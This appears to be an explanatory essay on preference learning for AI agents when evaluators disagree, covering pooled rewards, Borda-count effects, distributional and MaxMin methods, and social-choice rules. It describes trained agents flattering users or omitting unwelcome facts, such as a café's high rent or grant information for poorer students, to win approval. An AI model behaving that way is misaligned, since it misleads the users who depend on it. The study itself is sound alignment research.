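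The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one reading. Showing the relevant number for each clip worked for both readings, as did training people to work it out themselves, with ten people in each group. Changing the wording of the question helped only for some readings in some settings. In a new game, people trained to add up points still did so, but training in the other approach had no measurable effect, possibly because it had tired people out.

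More consistent answers didn't always produce a better agent. Training people to judge whether the moves were wise led to better learned rewards than training them to add up points.

These methods are suitable when evaluators disagree because the task is underspecified, but risky when they disagree because their tastes differ. Everyone in the delivery game had learned the same scoring rules, so the methods had no differences in taste to hide. If a developer trained the two tablet parents to mark the agent down for every question, their answers would agree much more. But the parent who liked being asked would still get an agent they didn't want, and the developer could no longer see this in the data.

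### When the user bears the result

Some disagreement will remain after a developer has dealt with mistakes, missing information and unclear tasks. One argument for taking it seriously is that the task gets done whichever style the agent uses, so the choice mostly affects the user's time, attention and comfort. The user usually knows best how much these matter. A parent who wants the tablet sorted out before dinner therefore doesn't have to justify disliking questions.

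Under this argument, the tastes of paid annotators count for less. Annotators don't have to live with the agent, so their preferences matter mainly as evidence of what users would want.

It also assumes that users can tell what they are getting and that the effects fall on them. Flattery can undermine the first assumption. Prolific found that more flattering answers won slightly more often, even after allowing for differences between models. Suppose someone shows an agent a plan for a café. One answer calls it promising, and the other points out that the rent is higher than the expected income. The owner may well prefer the first answer, and will also bear the loss. But if so, they prefer it partly because it left out the problem, so their vote is poor evidence of what they want.

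In *Position*, a paper arguing against training AI to follow people's combined preferences, Kazeev and Phan (2026) draw the line between adapting how an answer is presented and changing the answer itself. Under this rule, a kind tone and a gentle order of points are matters of style, but leaving out the rent changes the answer. They add that people say they want accuracy and honesty but reward agreement in the moment. If so, an agent trained on immediate reactions falls short of the accuracy and honesty its users say they want.

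### An agent that users prefer and understand less

Coding agents are a harder case, because users may know what they are giving up. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half worked with an agent that edited their code directly. The rest had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students had up to 50 minutes and didn't know they would be asked about the code afterwards.

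The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. They then did worse on 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what a particular part was for. The difference was more than 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually call large (p < 0.002).

In the final task, all students had to add features to their own game with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did no worse, and even slightly better, apparently because the agent had given them better code to start from. The advantage reversed once the researchers accounted for how well the first version worked. So the students' weaker understanding hurt their performance, but the better code made up for it within the session.

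Students preferred the agent even though they knew it left them with a weaker understanding. Even the chatbot group, who hadn't used the agent in the experiment, rated their wish to use an agent for new tasks at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for the chatbot. They rated being able to switch between the two at 4.1. Written comments were split. One student wished the agent had explained where code belongs, while another saw little point in learning something that an AI could build.

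Whether these preferences harm the students depends on what the code is for. Balepur and colleagues accept that speed may be enough for a personal project. A student who wants to pass an exam loses something they care about, and one participant admitted that rarely reviewing the agent's changes would be "detrimental in the long run". If the code runs a hospital's booking system, the programmer's preference is no longer a private matter, because patients also depend on somebody understanding the code.

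Balepur and colleagues suggest that agents could discourage low-effort requests, for example by having users review their code and rewrite the request in technical terms before the agent continues. Agent users who rephrased the requirements in technical terms answered 74% of the questions correctly, compared with 65% for those who copied the requirements, though the two groups had scored about the same on a quiz before the main task. But only nine students used technical terms, and most of them also copied requirements at other times. Balepur and colleagues also want agents to involve users more in reviewing changes. Seven agent users who accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for six who let changes through automatically, but the first group had also done better on the quiz. The researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory. An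 option to switch between a fast mode and a teaching mode would fit the students' answers better than a refusal would.

### Haste at other people's expense

An agent that hurries can shift risk to people who have no say. Dandekar and colleagues describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. If the only person in danger is a passenger who knows the risk, there is a case for letting them choose. On a city street, a faster driving style saves the passenger two minutes but leaves a cyclist with less room and much of the risk.

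Asking more passengers doesn't solve this, since they all benefit from speed. The developer could ask cyclists too, include the risk to them in the reward, or set a limit that passengers can't change. All of these options still allow some risk, since requiring zero risk would rule out driving. But a preference for speed that puts other people at risk should count much less than a preference for fewer questions.

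### Fixed floors and the charge of paternalism

Kazeev and Phan propose a floor that no user's preferences can lower. An agent should solve the user's problem as competently as it can, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. Above the floor, people can have whatever language, tone, conventions and trade-offs they like. The main advantage is that developers can check much of the floor without asking whether users approved. For example, they can compare an agent's forecasts with what happened, or test whether it expresses the same confidence when someone rephrases a question.

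The obvious objection is that it is paternalistic for a developer to overrule adults about what is good for them. Kazeev and Phan take this seriously enough to forbid helpful lies. An agent that judged itself only by results might exaggerate a treatment's benefits so that patients keep taking it. They call flattery and helpful lies "mirror images" because both mislead people, flattery to win approval and helpful lies to improve people's lives.

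The paternalism objection is weakest against a rule of honesty. The café owner who hears about the rent can still open the café, and now knows what they are choosing. The objection is much stronger against an agent that won't write code until the user has studied it, because that takes away an option the user understood and wanted. A limit on dangerous driving isn't paternalistic in this sense, since it protects the cyclist from the passenger's choice.

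Someone also has to set the floor, and Kazeev and Phan acknowledge the objection that it reflects a particular culture, since laws differ between countries and some require silence or even false statements. They also concede that a perfectly strict standard wouldn't survive, because people would abandon an assistant that lectured them for requesting a sales pitch. Their compromise is an agent that writes the persuasive pitch but doesn't invent a customer's testimonial. They argue that outside measures still decide which direction is better and that only the strictness is a practical matter. But the strictness then depends partly on what users will put up with, and so on their preferences.

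The floor also covers less than it seems to, since it rules out the flattering answer about the café but not the coding agent. Kazeev and Phan measure competence by the user's own goal, and a student who only wants a working game gets one. The floor doesn't rule out either style of driving, because both were legal in Dandekar and colleagues' videos. Protecting the cyclist requires a separate limit on risk to others, which somebody has to set.

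The tablet agent can ask first or answer at once without breaking any of these rules. Both parents' preferences are honest, informed and harmless, so a developer has no good reason to discount either.

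## What one reward learns from evaluators who disagree

A developer who wants to train an agent that respects both parents' preferences would usually give everyone's comparisons to one reward model, without recording who made which. The resulting pooled reward doesn't reliably favour what most evaluators want or what is best for them on average.

Take two agents: Quick, which answers at once, and Careful, which asks and checks first. Suppose that 60% of evaluators slightly prefer Quick, that 40% strongly prefer Careful, and that a scale from 0 to 10 captures how much each agent is worth to them:

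| Evaluators | Value of Quick | Value of Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (60%) | 10 | 9 |
| Minority (40%) | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 9.4 |

Careful is much better than Quick on average, because it gives each person in the majority one point less and each person in the minority ten points more.

### How hesitation changes the result

If everyone always picks their favourite, Quick wins 60% of the votes. To fit this share, the reward model scores Quick higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so training pushes the agent towards Quick.

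Evaluators may instead choose as the Bradley–Terry formula describes, with the values in the table as their scores. People in the majority see a difference of only one point, so they pick Quick 73% of the time. People in the minority see a difference of ten points and pick Careful practically every time. Careful's share of the votes is then

0.6 × 0.27 + 0.4 × 1.00 = 0.56

and the pooled reward favours Careful by 0.25. Nobody values either agent differently than before. The majority just hesitates more, and Careful wins whenever the majority picks Quick less than 83% of the time.

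*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) explains why this matters. When people always pick their favourite, their votes don't show how strongly they prefer it. Suppose the minority valued Quick at 9 instead of 0. Quick would then have the higher average, 9.6 against 9.4, but the votes would still split 60 to 40, and no method could distinguish the two cases using only the votes. Hesitation adds some of the missing information, because under the formula people waver more when they care less.

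The true averages differ by 3.4 points, but the pooled scores differ by only 0.25, partly because strong and even stronger preferences produce nearly the same votes. Someone who sees a difference of five points already picks their favourite 99.3% of the time, so doubling the difference hardly changes their votes.

Careful would also win if the majority cared a great deal about speed but answered at random a little more than a third of the time, perhaps because they were rushing through the questions. The reward model would then treat their random answers as evidence of a weak preference for speed.

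### The Borda count

With more than two agents, the result also depends on which other agents the evaluators see. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when judgements depend on "hidden context", a pooled reward ranks the options by their Borda count, under conditions set out below. Hidden context is anything that affects a judgement but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who the evaluator is or how they understood the instructions. An option's Borda count is the average probability that an evaluator prefers it to another option in the set. The name comes from a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it.

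Add a third agent, Chatty, which asks, checks and then explains everything at length. The majority ranks it last, behind Quick and Careful. The minority ranks it between Careful and Quick. If everyone always picks the agent they prefer, the win rates are:

| Agent | Against Quick | Against Careful | Against Chatty | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Careful | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
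| Chatty | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Careful now ranks first, although no evaluator has changed their mind about Quick and Careful and none likes Chatty best. The fitted scores put Careful 0.31 above Quick, which implies that Careful wins 58% of their direct comparisons, but it actually wins 40%.

Including Chatty gives a crude indication of how strong each group's preference is, since the minority ranks two agents above Quick while the majority ranks only one above Careful. But a different third agent can have the opposite effect. If the developer replaces Chatty with Hasty, which everyone ranks directly below Quick, Quick's Borda count is 80% and Careful's is 40%.

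The theorem assumes that evaluators compare every pair of options equally often, that comparisons are unlimited, and that the reward model can give any score to any option. A real reward model learns from limited data and must generalise to answers nobody has compared, so it will follow the Borda count only approximately.

The proof rests on a property of the best fit. For each option, the number of wins that the model predicts must equal the number it actually had, because otherwise the algorithm could improve the fit by raising or lowering that option's score. Now suppose that A had more wins than B, but the model gave A the same score or a lower one. The model would then predict that A does no better than B against any third option, and that A wins no more than half of its comparisons with B. It would therefore predict no more wins for A than for B, which contradicts the assumption that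 A had more. (The full proof adds a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a best fit exists and doesn't affect the ranking.)

Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that this ranking matches the averages if people's deviations from the average are independent between options and equally spread for each of them, as with random errors of the same typical size. Quick and Careful don't meet this condition, because the value of Quick varies by ten points between evaluators and that of Careful by only one.

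Outside this case, the ranking can go wrong even if the majority always votes for the option with the higher average. In one of the paper's examples, 60% of people value option A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value option B at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values option C at 2. A has by far the highest average and wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. But B wins 90% of its comparisons with C, so it ranks first, with a Borda count of 65% to A's 60%.

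The researchers imagine an assistant that advises school students on university applications. Most of its customers have wealthy parents and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the US. A pooled reward teaches the assistant to mention the grant less, which slightly improves the advice for most users but leaves out information that poorer students badly need.

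Evaluators can also gain by misreporting their preferences, a known weakness of the Borda count. With Chatty in the set, the majority could claim to prefer Chatty to Careful. Careful's count would fall to 40%, Chatty's would rise to 50%, and Quick would win with 60%. Paid annotators have little reason to try this, but users who know their votes shape a product might.

### How much average value can be lost

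To measure the damage, Gölz and colleagues divide the highest average value any policy could achieve by the average value of the trained policy. They call the worst-case ratio the method's distortion. When the pooled reward selects Quick, the ratio is 9.4/6, or about 1.6.

Some loss is unavoidable if each evaluator gives only one comparison, even when everyone follows the Bradley–Terry formula. Let s be the difference in score between the best and the worst possible value, which is 10 in the running example. Then no method can guarantee a ratio below

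(s/2) × (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

which is almost exactly 5 for s = 10. Without a brake that keeps the agent close to its starting model, the ratio for a pooled reward is never more than the square of this number, or 25.

To see where the 5 comes from, suppose that 31.6% of people value one special option at 10 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special option at 0 and all others at 1. The larger group's preferences are weak, so it often votes for the special option, and every comparison splits 50-50. The special option is worth 3.2 on average and the others 0.7, but the votes can't be used to identify it, so a method can only pick at random. As the larger group's preference gets weaker and the group sizes adjust to keep the votes even, the ratio of these averages approaches 5. If each person judged several pairs and the data recorded who made each judgment, a method could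 in principle find the special option, because the same people would always choose it.

The brake can make things much worse. Suppose that 999 people in 1,000 value answer A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, and that the remaining person values C at 10 and A and B at 0. Evaluators mostly compare A with B or C, and hardly ever compare B with C. C beats A about 0.10% of the time and B beats A only 0.06% of the time, because the one person who values C almost always chooses it over A, while the other 999 almost never choose B over A. The pooled reward therefore ranks C above B. This is harmless as long as the agent can give answer A. But if the starting model almost never gives A and the brake holds the agent close to that model, the agent has to choose between B and C. It chooses C, which is worth 0.01 on average, even though B is worth about 1.

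Gölz and colleagues prove that in cases like this the loss can grow exponentially with s. The example works only if evaluators see A thousands of times as often as B or C, which is unlikely if the compared answers come from the starting model. They leave open how large the loss can be when the answers do come from that model. They also warn about the voting site Chatbot Arena, because it fits the same kind of score and shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

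### Giving each answer a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional method is meant to reveal hidden disagreement that a single score conceals. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, the range is a bell curve with a mean μ and a spread σ, and the model predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is one point higher and both spreads are 0.5, A wins 92% of the time. If both spreads are 2, it wins only 64%. A second version divides the scale into ten levels and gives each level a probability. Training fits the ranges to the observed choices in the usual way.

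Estimating an answer's spread requires comparing it with many others, because a 60/40 vote on a single pair fits a small gap with small spreads as well as a large gap with large ones. An answer that beats excellent answers and also loses to poor ones needs a wide spread.

In a simulation, the researchers numbered the options from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number to everyone. Options from 0.8 up were worth either twice their number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip, so their average value was still their number. An ordinary reward model closely followed the Borda count, which ranks option 0.9 equal to option 0.4. The distributional model correctly gave wide ranges to the options above 0.8.

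To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues use r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers' means. The rest comes from the spread within each answer's range, so more hidden disagreement should mean a lower r². They tested this on a collection of conversations in which people had chosen the more helpful answer in one half and the less harmful answer in the other:

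| Training data | r², bell-curve version | r², ten-level version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both together | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the two criteria lowers r² in both versions. But an r² of 0.53 comes from mixed criteria in one version and a single criterion in the other, so a developer would need a comparison set to interpret it.

The researchers also tested the models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on both criteria scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of the pairs. The ten-level model did so in 32.1% when the researchers ranked answers by their means, but in 13.4% when they used the bottom 1% of each range. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions was 66.2% either way, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The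 researchers didn't train a chatbot with these reward models, so the figures only show how the reward models rank answers.

Choosing by the low end of the range would also select Careful, which is worth at least 9 to everyone, over Quick, which is worth nothing to some. But as a general policy, this gives small groups a veto, because an answer that 98% of people love and 2% hate would lose to one that everyone finds mediocre.

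A wide range also doesn't show why the judgements vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues count both random errors and differences in taste as hidden context, so the method can flag an answer for a closer look but can't distinguish careless evaluators from evaluators with different tastes.

### A compromise that suits nobody

Careful is a good compromise because the majority likes it almost as much as Quick. But a pooled reward can also favour compromises that are bad for everyone. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with one person who likes iced coffee and another who likes it hot. A model trained on their combined choices learned to serve it lukewarm.

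The same thing can happen with the length of answers. Suppose one rater values short and long answers at 10 and medium ones at 1. This rater almost never picks a medium answer. Now suppose there are two raters instead. The first values short answers at 10, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0, and the second values them at 0, 1 and 10. When a short answer is compared with a medium one, the first rater picks the short one, but the second picks the medium one 73% of the time because they value it one point more. Across both raters, medium answers therefore win 37% of their comparisons with either extreme.

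If the starting model produces all three lengths equally often and the brake constant is 1, an agent trained on the single rater's choices gives a medium-length answer less than 0.01% of the time. An agent trained on the two raters' choices gives one 22% of the time, although neither rater wants one.

Dumoulin and colleagues tested this using language models as raters. They trained one model on sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and another on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, then had them judge 32,768 pairs of sentences. In one dataset, a randomly chosen model judged each pair, and in the other, a single artificial rater combined both models' preferences and so favored both short and long sentences. A model trained on the single rater's choices learned to write short and long sentences, while one trained on the two raters' choices wrote medium-length sentences much more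 often than either rater would have.

The long-sentence rater preferred medium sentences to short ones about 75% of the time, and the short-sentence rater preferred medium sentences to long ones about 98% of the time. So medium sentences won many comparisons as each rater's second choice.

In the coffee example, the approach separated the two people's preferences without information about who had made which choice, but it failed with the sentences.

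### The impossibility argument of MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, claim to prove that a single reward cannot align a model with diverse preferences. Their argument has these premises:

1. Evaluators belong to a fixed number of subgroups. Subgroup u makes up a share η of the judgements.
2. Each subgroup chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula. Its reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and the size of the features is at most D.
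3. The difference between two subgroups is the total variation distance between their choice probabilities. For a single pair of options, this is simply the difference between the two probabilities.
4. The pooled reward exactly reproduces the combined votes.
5. One subgroup stands out. Its distance from some other subgroup j is larger, by an amount ε, than the distance of any third subgroup from j.
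6. No policy involved gives any answer a probability below some number c.

The majority picks Quick 73% of the time and the minority almost never does, so the distance between them is 0.73. With only two subgroups, ε equals this distance. Pooling moves the predicted votes away from the minority's by at least ε(1 − η), which is 0.73 × 0.6 = 0.44. This matches the earlier result, where the pooled reward predicts 56% of votes for Careful, compared with 100% among the minority.

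Different choice probabilities require different rewards, and the second premise limits how fast the probabilities can change as the reward changes. The weights of the pooled reward must therefore differ from the minority's by at least ε(1 − η)/4D. Different rewards in turn lead to different policies. So the policy trained on the pooled reward must score worse for the minority than the policy it would get from its own reward, and the theorem states by how much:

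loss ≥ λ·c·ε(1 − η) / (64·β²·D²)

Here β is the brake constant, and λ (the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix) is close to zero if some combination of features hardly varies between answers.

The theorem guarantees some loss, but the guaranteed amount can be tiny. In the running example, with one feature for each agent, a starting model that uses both equally often, and β = 1, the minority's own policy would use Quick about once in 22,000 times. That makes c at most 1/22,000 and the bound about 0.0000003 points. The minority actually loses 3.7 points, so the bound is correct but gives almost no indication of how badly the pooled reward serves them. For a language model the bound will usually be smaller still, because any particular long answer has a very low probability. A strong brake, similar subgroups or overlapping features shrink it further.

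The published proof also omits the squares on two factors, c and ε(1 − η), although its own steps imply that both should be squared. Neither factor is larger than 1, so squaring them would make the bound smaller.

Several of the proof's premises are also open to doubt. There may be no fixed subgroups, because tastes may vary gradually or with the task. If two minorities are equally far from the rest, neither stands out and ε can be zero. With three or more options, a pooled reward usually can't reproduce the combined votes exactly. In the Chatty example, it predicted that Careful would win a comparison 58% of the time, but Careful won 40%. Rejecting these premises undermines the proof, but it doesn't show that a pooled reward works well.

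A more basic limitation is that the theorem compares the pooled policy with a policy made for one subgroup alone. If the subgroups want different things, any single policy will serve at least one of them worse than its own policy would. Giving everyone Careful, for example, leaves the majority a point worse off, however well a developer has learned their preferences.

### The MaxMin remedy and its results

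Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy learns a separate reward for each subgroup, then uses these rewards to train a single policy. This requires data that record who made each judgement. The algorithm assigns each evaluator to the reward model that best fits their choices, retrains each model on the choices of its assigned evaluators, and repeats. It then trains the policy step by step, each time raising the expected score of whichever subgroup is currently worst off.

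With the values in the table, this method favours Careful. But comparisons determine only the differences between a subgroup's scores, so the majority's two scores could both be 20 points lower and still fit the same comparisons. The majority would then count as the worse-off group, and the method would favour Quick. The method therefore needs a common scale for the subgroups' scores, which comparisons alone don't provide.

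In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated evaluators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. The model trained on a single reward wrote positive but long reviews, while the one trained with MaxMin wrote reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy case, because neither group minded what the other wanted.

The larger experiments used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and three pairs of subgroups with opposite preferences. GPT-4 played the evaluators. In the first pair, one subgroup wanted answers a primary school pupil could understand, and the other wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could understand. When the subgroups were the same size, the single reward model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When the first subgroup had ten times as many evaluators, the model's accuracy was 72% for that subgroup and 42% for the other,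 which is worse than guessing.

When the two subgroups disagree about a pair, one reward model can't match both. So if they judged the same pairs, the results with equal numbers mean that they agreed on at least 37% of them. Their preferences may therefore have been less opposed than the instructions suggest.

The algorithm sorted all the evaluators into the right subgroups after four rounds. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers to 50 prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B. These are the percentages of wins by each subgroup's standard, with the subgroup that was larger in the unequal mix first:

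| What the two subgroups want | MaxMin | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for a pupil / only for a PhD student | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| Concise / very informative | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Friendly and funny / unfriendly | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

With a 10-to-1 mix, the model trained on a single reward did worse for the smaller subgroup than the untrained model in all three tests. MaxMin did better than the single reward for both subgroups in every test. However, its reward models seem to have learned from equal groups, so the fairest comparison is with the single reward trained on equal groups. Averaged over both subgroups, MaxMin's lead there is only 1 to 5 points. If each figure is based on 50 answers, its margin of error is about 14 points, so the consistent direction of the differences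 is better evidence than the size of any one of them.

### When one reward is enough

A pooled reward is the right choice when evaluators want the same thing and differ only by chance. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) analyses how much data a reward model needs if it can vary from person to person. When everyone shares the same preferences, letting the model vary can't improve the best achievable accuracy, and it generally increases the number of comparisons needed.

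One reward can also serve people who want different things if the difference shows in their requests. When Siththaranjan and colleagues prepared their test, they found that the prompts judged for harmlessness in the original data looked so different from those judged for helpfulness that a single model inferred which criterion applied. To hide the criterion, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite one. An agent could likewise learn to skip its questions when a parent writes that dinner is in ten minutes.

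If the difference stays hidden, one reward is adequate only when there is one option that everybody finds nearly as good as their favourite and the comparisons identify it. Careful meets the first requirement. Giving it to everyone brings the average to 9.4, compared with 10 if each person got their favourite agent. Whether the pooled reward selects Careful depends on how much the majority hesitates and which other agents the evaluators see. The agent must also be able to produce that option without moving too far from its starting model.

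Sometimes no single answer satisfies everyone. Barreto and colleagues imagine a question where 51% of users want one answer and 49% want the other. An agent that always gives the more popular answer disappoints 49% of users every time. An agent that gives each answer in proportion to its popularity disappoints every user about half the time. More comparisons or a better-fitting reward wouldn't help, because the agent still wouldn't know which answer a given user wanted.

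## Rules for combining evaluators' preferences

Sometimes a developer can ship only one behaviour, even when they know what each user wants. A robot that shares a corridor with twenty office workers moves at one speed, and all the players in an online game see the same character. In these cases the developer needs an aggregation rule to turn many evaluators' preferences into one choice. Anyone who trains on a pooled reward already uses such a rule, roughly the Borda count, usually without having chosen it.

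Take ten evaluators and three agents. Seven evaluators want speed and three want style. For now, assume that a value of 6 means the same to all of them:

| Agent | Value to each of the seven | Value to each of the three | Average | Lowest value | Product of all ten values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 0 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | about 60 million |

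Quick has the highest average. It also wins a majority vote against each of the other agents, seven to three, and its Borda count is 70%, against 50% for Balanced and 30% for Careful. Balanced wins if the developer judges each agent by the evaluator it serves worst (the max-min rule) or multiplies the evaluators' values together (the Nash product, which John Nash used in 1950 to describe a fair bargain). More votes from these ten people wouldn't settle which agent to choose, because the table already contains everything they think about the three agents.

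### What each rule counts

The rules differ in what they count and therefore in what a developer has to find out. Here u₁ to uₙ are the values that one agent has for the n evaluators:

| Rule | What the chosen agent has most of | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (u₁ + … + uₙ) / n | How large one person's gain is next to another's loss |
| Majority | More than half the votes against every other agent | Which of two agents each person prefers |
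| Borda count | Average share of votes against the other agents | The share of votes for every pair |
| Max-min | The smallest of u₁, …, uₙ | Who is worse off than whom |
| Nash product | u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ | What counts as zero for each person |

Averaging follows the utilitarian principle that a point of value counts the same whoever receives it. Moving from Balanced to Quick gives seven people 4 points each and takes 6 points from each of the other three, a gain of 28 against a loss of 18. The obvious objection is that the higher total doesn't compensate the three people who lose everything, because all the gains go to the other seven.

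Majority rule counts every vote equally, however strongly each evaluator feels. Quick would still win if the seven valued Balanced at 9.9, even though with Balanced they would each lose only a tenth of a point and the other three would each gain 6 points.

The Borda count favours agents that do well against the whole field, so the result depends on which agents are in it, as with Chatty and Hasty in the last section. Even adding near-copies can change the winner. If the developer adds two slightly worse copies of Balanced, which everyone ranks directly below the original, Balanced wins 30% of its votes against Quick, 70% against Careful and 100% against each copy. Its average is now 75%, which overtakes Quick's unchanged 70%. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that a chatbot may well produce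 several nearly identical answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe a fix that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though someone then has to decide which answers count as close.

Max-min picks the agent that is best for whoever does worst. The trouble is that it can impose large losses on everyone else to give that person a small gain. Suppose nine people value one agent at 10 and another at 2, while a tenth, who is hard to please, values them at 1 and 2. Max-min picks the second agent, so nine people lose 8 points each and the tenth gains 1.

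The Nash product multiplies the evaluators' values together, so gains and losses count in percentage terms. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one answer worth 2 to everybody and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but the first answer has the higher product, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. In the table of ten evaluators, the product rule would select Quick if Quick were worth at least 1.9 to the three who want style, whereas max-min would select it only if it were worth 6 to them. Under the product rule, anyone who values an agent at exactly zero also vetoes it, so it matters a great deal where the zero of the scale is set.

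### Tossing a coin

Now suppose Balanced gives everyone only 4. If the agent tosses a fair coin before each task to choose between behaving like Quick and Careful, both groups have an expected value of 5, which is better than Balanced. A developer who applies max-min to these expected values will choose the coin toss.

With lotteries allowed, the average is still highest when the agent uses Quick every time, since no mixture can bring it above 7. The Nash product is highest when the agent behaves like Quick in 70% of tasks and like Careful in 30%, so each group gets its preferred behaviour in proportion to its size. The three who want style can then expect only 3, less than they would get from Balanced.

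How good an expected value of 5 is depends on how often the coin is tossed. If the agent tosses it before every task, both groups will average close to 5 over a few hundred tasks. If the developer tosses it only once, on the day of release, one group gets nothing for as long as the product exists. Tossing before every task may also have a drawback that the table leaves out, because many people dislike an agent that asks three questions one day and none the next.

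### Harsanyi's case for a weighted average

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for averages in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern, so that numbers like those in the table can represent them and a coin toss is worth the mean of its two outcomes. He assumed the same of whoever chooses for the group, here the developer. He also assumed that the developer respects unanimity, meaning that the developer prefers a gamble whenever everyone else does and is indifferent whenever everyone else is. From these premises he proved that the developer must rank options by a weighted sum,

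W = w₁·u₁ + w₂·u₂ + … + wₙ·uₙ

in which no weight is negative.

Max-min breaks either independence or unanimity, depending on how the developer applies it. In the case where Balanced gives everyone 4, Quick and Careful are equally good under max-min because each gives somebody 0. If the developer looks at the lowest expected score before the toss, the coin scores 5 and beats both. But under von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, a toss between two equally good options can't be better than either of them. If the developer looks at the lowest score after the toss, the coin scores 0 and Balanced wins with 4, which breaks unanimity because all ten evaluators prefer the coin.

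Peter Diamond replied in 1967 that the coin is better than either Quick or Careful because it gives both groups a fair chance, and that the independence condition is therefore wrong for choices of this kind. A defender of Harsanyi can answer that people value a fair chance, so it belongs in their values and not in the rule for combining them. This saves the theorem but makes the values harder to measure. Amartya Sen objected that the numbers describe how people choose between gambles, and that treating them as amounts of well-being requires a further argument. Without that argument, the theorem establishes the form of the developer's ranking but gives no reason to think that the sum measures anything people should care about.

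The theorem also does not specify the weights. If the three evaluators who want style each have a weight of 2 and the others each have a weight of 1, Quick scores 70, Careful 60 and Balanced 78. A developer can therefore accept all of Harsanyi's premises and still ship Balanced, though they should explain the unequal weights to the other seven evaluators.

Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, on the grounds that an impartial person should choose as if they were equally likely to be any member of the group. Such a person has a 70% chance of wanting speed, so Quick has an expected value of 7 and Balanced has 6.

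### Rawls and the person who does worst

John Rawls used a similar thought experiment in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and reached a different conclusion. He imagined people choosing the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be. He denied that they should assume an equal chance of being each person. In his view, it makes sense to make the worst position as good as possible when people have no sound basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious choice guarantees, and could not accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives.

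Harsanyi objected that such caution would be absurd in ordinary life. A person who always guarded against the worst outcome would turn down a much better job in another city because the flight there might crash. Rawls's partial answer was that he meant the principle for the basic institutions of a society and for goods such as rights, opportunities and income, not for small decisions or for people's satisfaction.

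The choice between Quick and Balanced, as a matter of taste, meets none of his three conditions. The developer knows that seven evaluators want speed and three want style. The gain from 6 to 10 may be well worth having. The worst outcome is an agent with an irritating manner, which people put up with in colleagues every day. So the worst-off principle is rather weak here. The hard-to-please evaluator makes it look weaker still, because the principle lets one person's fussiness decide what nine others get.

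The same numbers could come from a much more serious case. Suppose the agent is the only way to book a medical appointment, and the three evaluators can't follow Quick because they are still learning the language. A value of 0 then means no appointment. Most people would think the seven should give up some convenience so that the other three can see a doctor, even if the total came out lower. T. M. Scanlon defended a distinction of this kind in *Preference and Urgency* (1975). In his example, someone would rather build a monument to his god than eat properly, but he still has a weaker claim to help with the monument than to help with getting food.

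To apply this distinction, a developer has to find out why an evaluator gave a low score, which votes and ratings don't record. In the clearest cases, a minimum standard that no user's preferences can lower would rule out Quick before anyone counts votes.

There is some reason to favor the worst-off people even when only taste is at stake. A product involves hundreds of decisions about style. The losses roughly even out if different people lose each time, but if the same three people lose every time, they end up with a product that somebody else would have enjoyed, even though no single decision did them significant harm. It therefore makes more sense to apply the principle of favoring the worst-off to the product as a whole than to each decision separately.

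### What a point is worth to somebody else

In the table, we assumed that a 6 means the same to everyone. In practice, one evaluator uses the whole scale from 0 to 10 and another puts everything between 4 and 6, and we can't directly observe whether the second one cares less.

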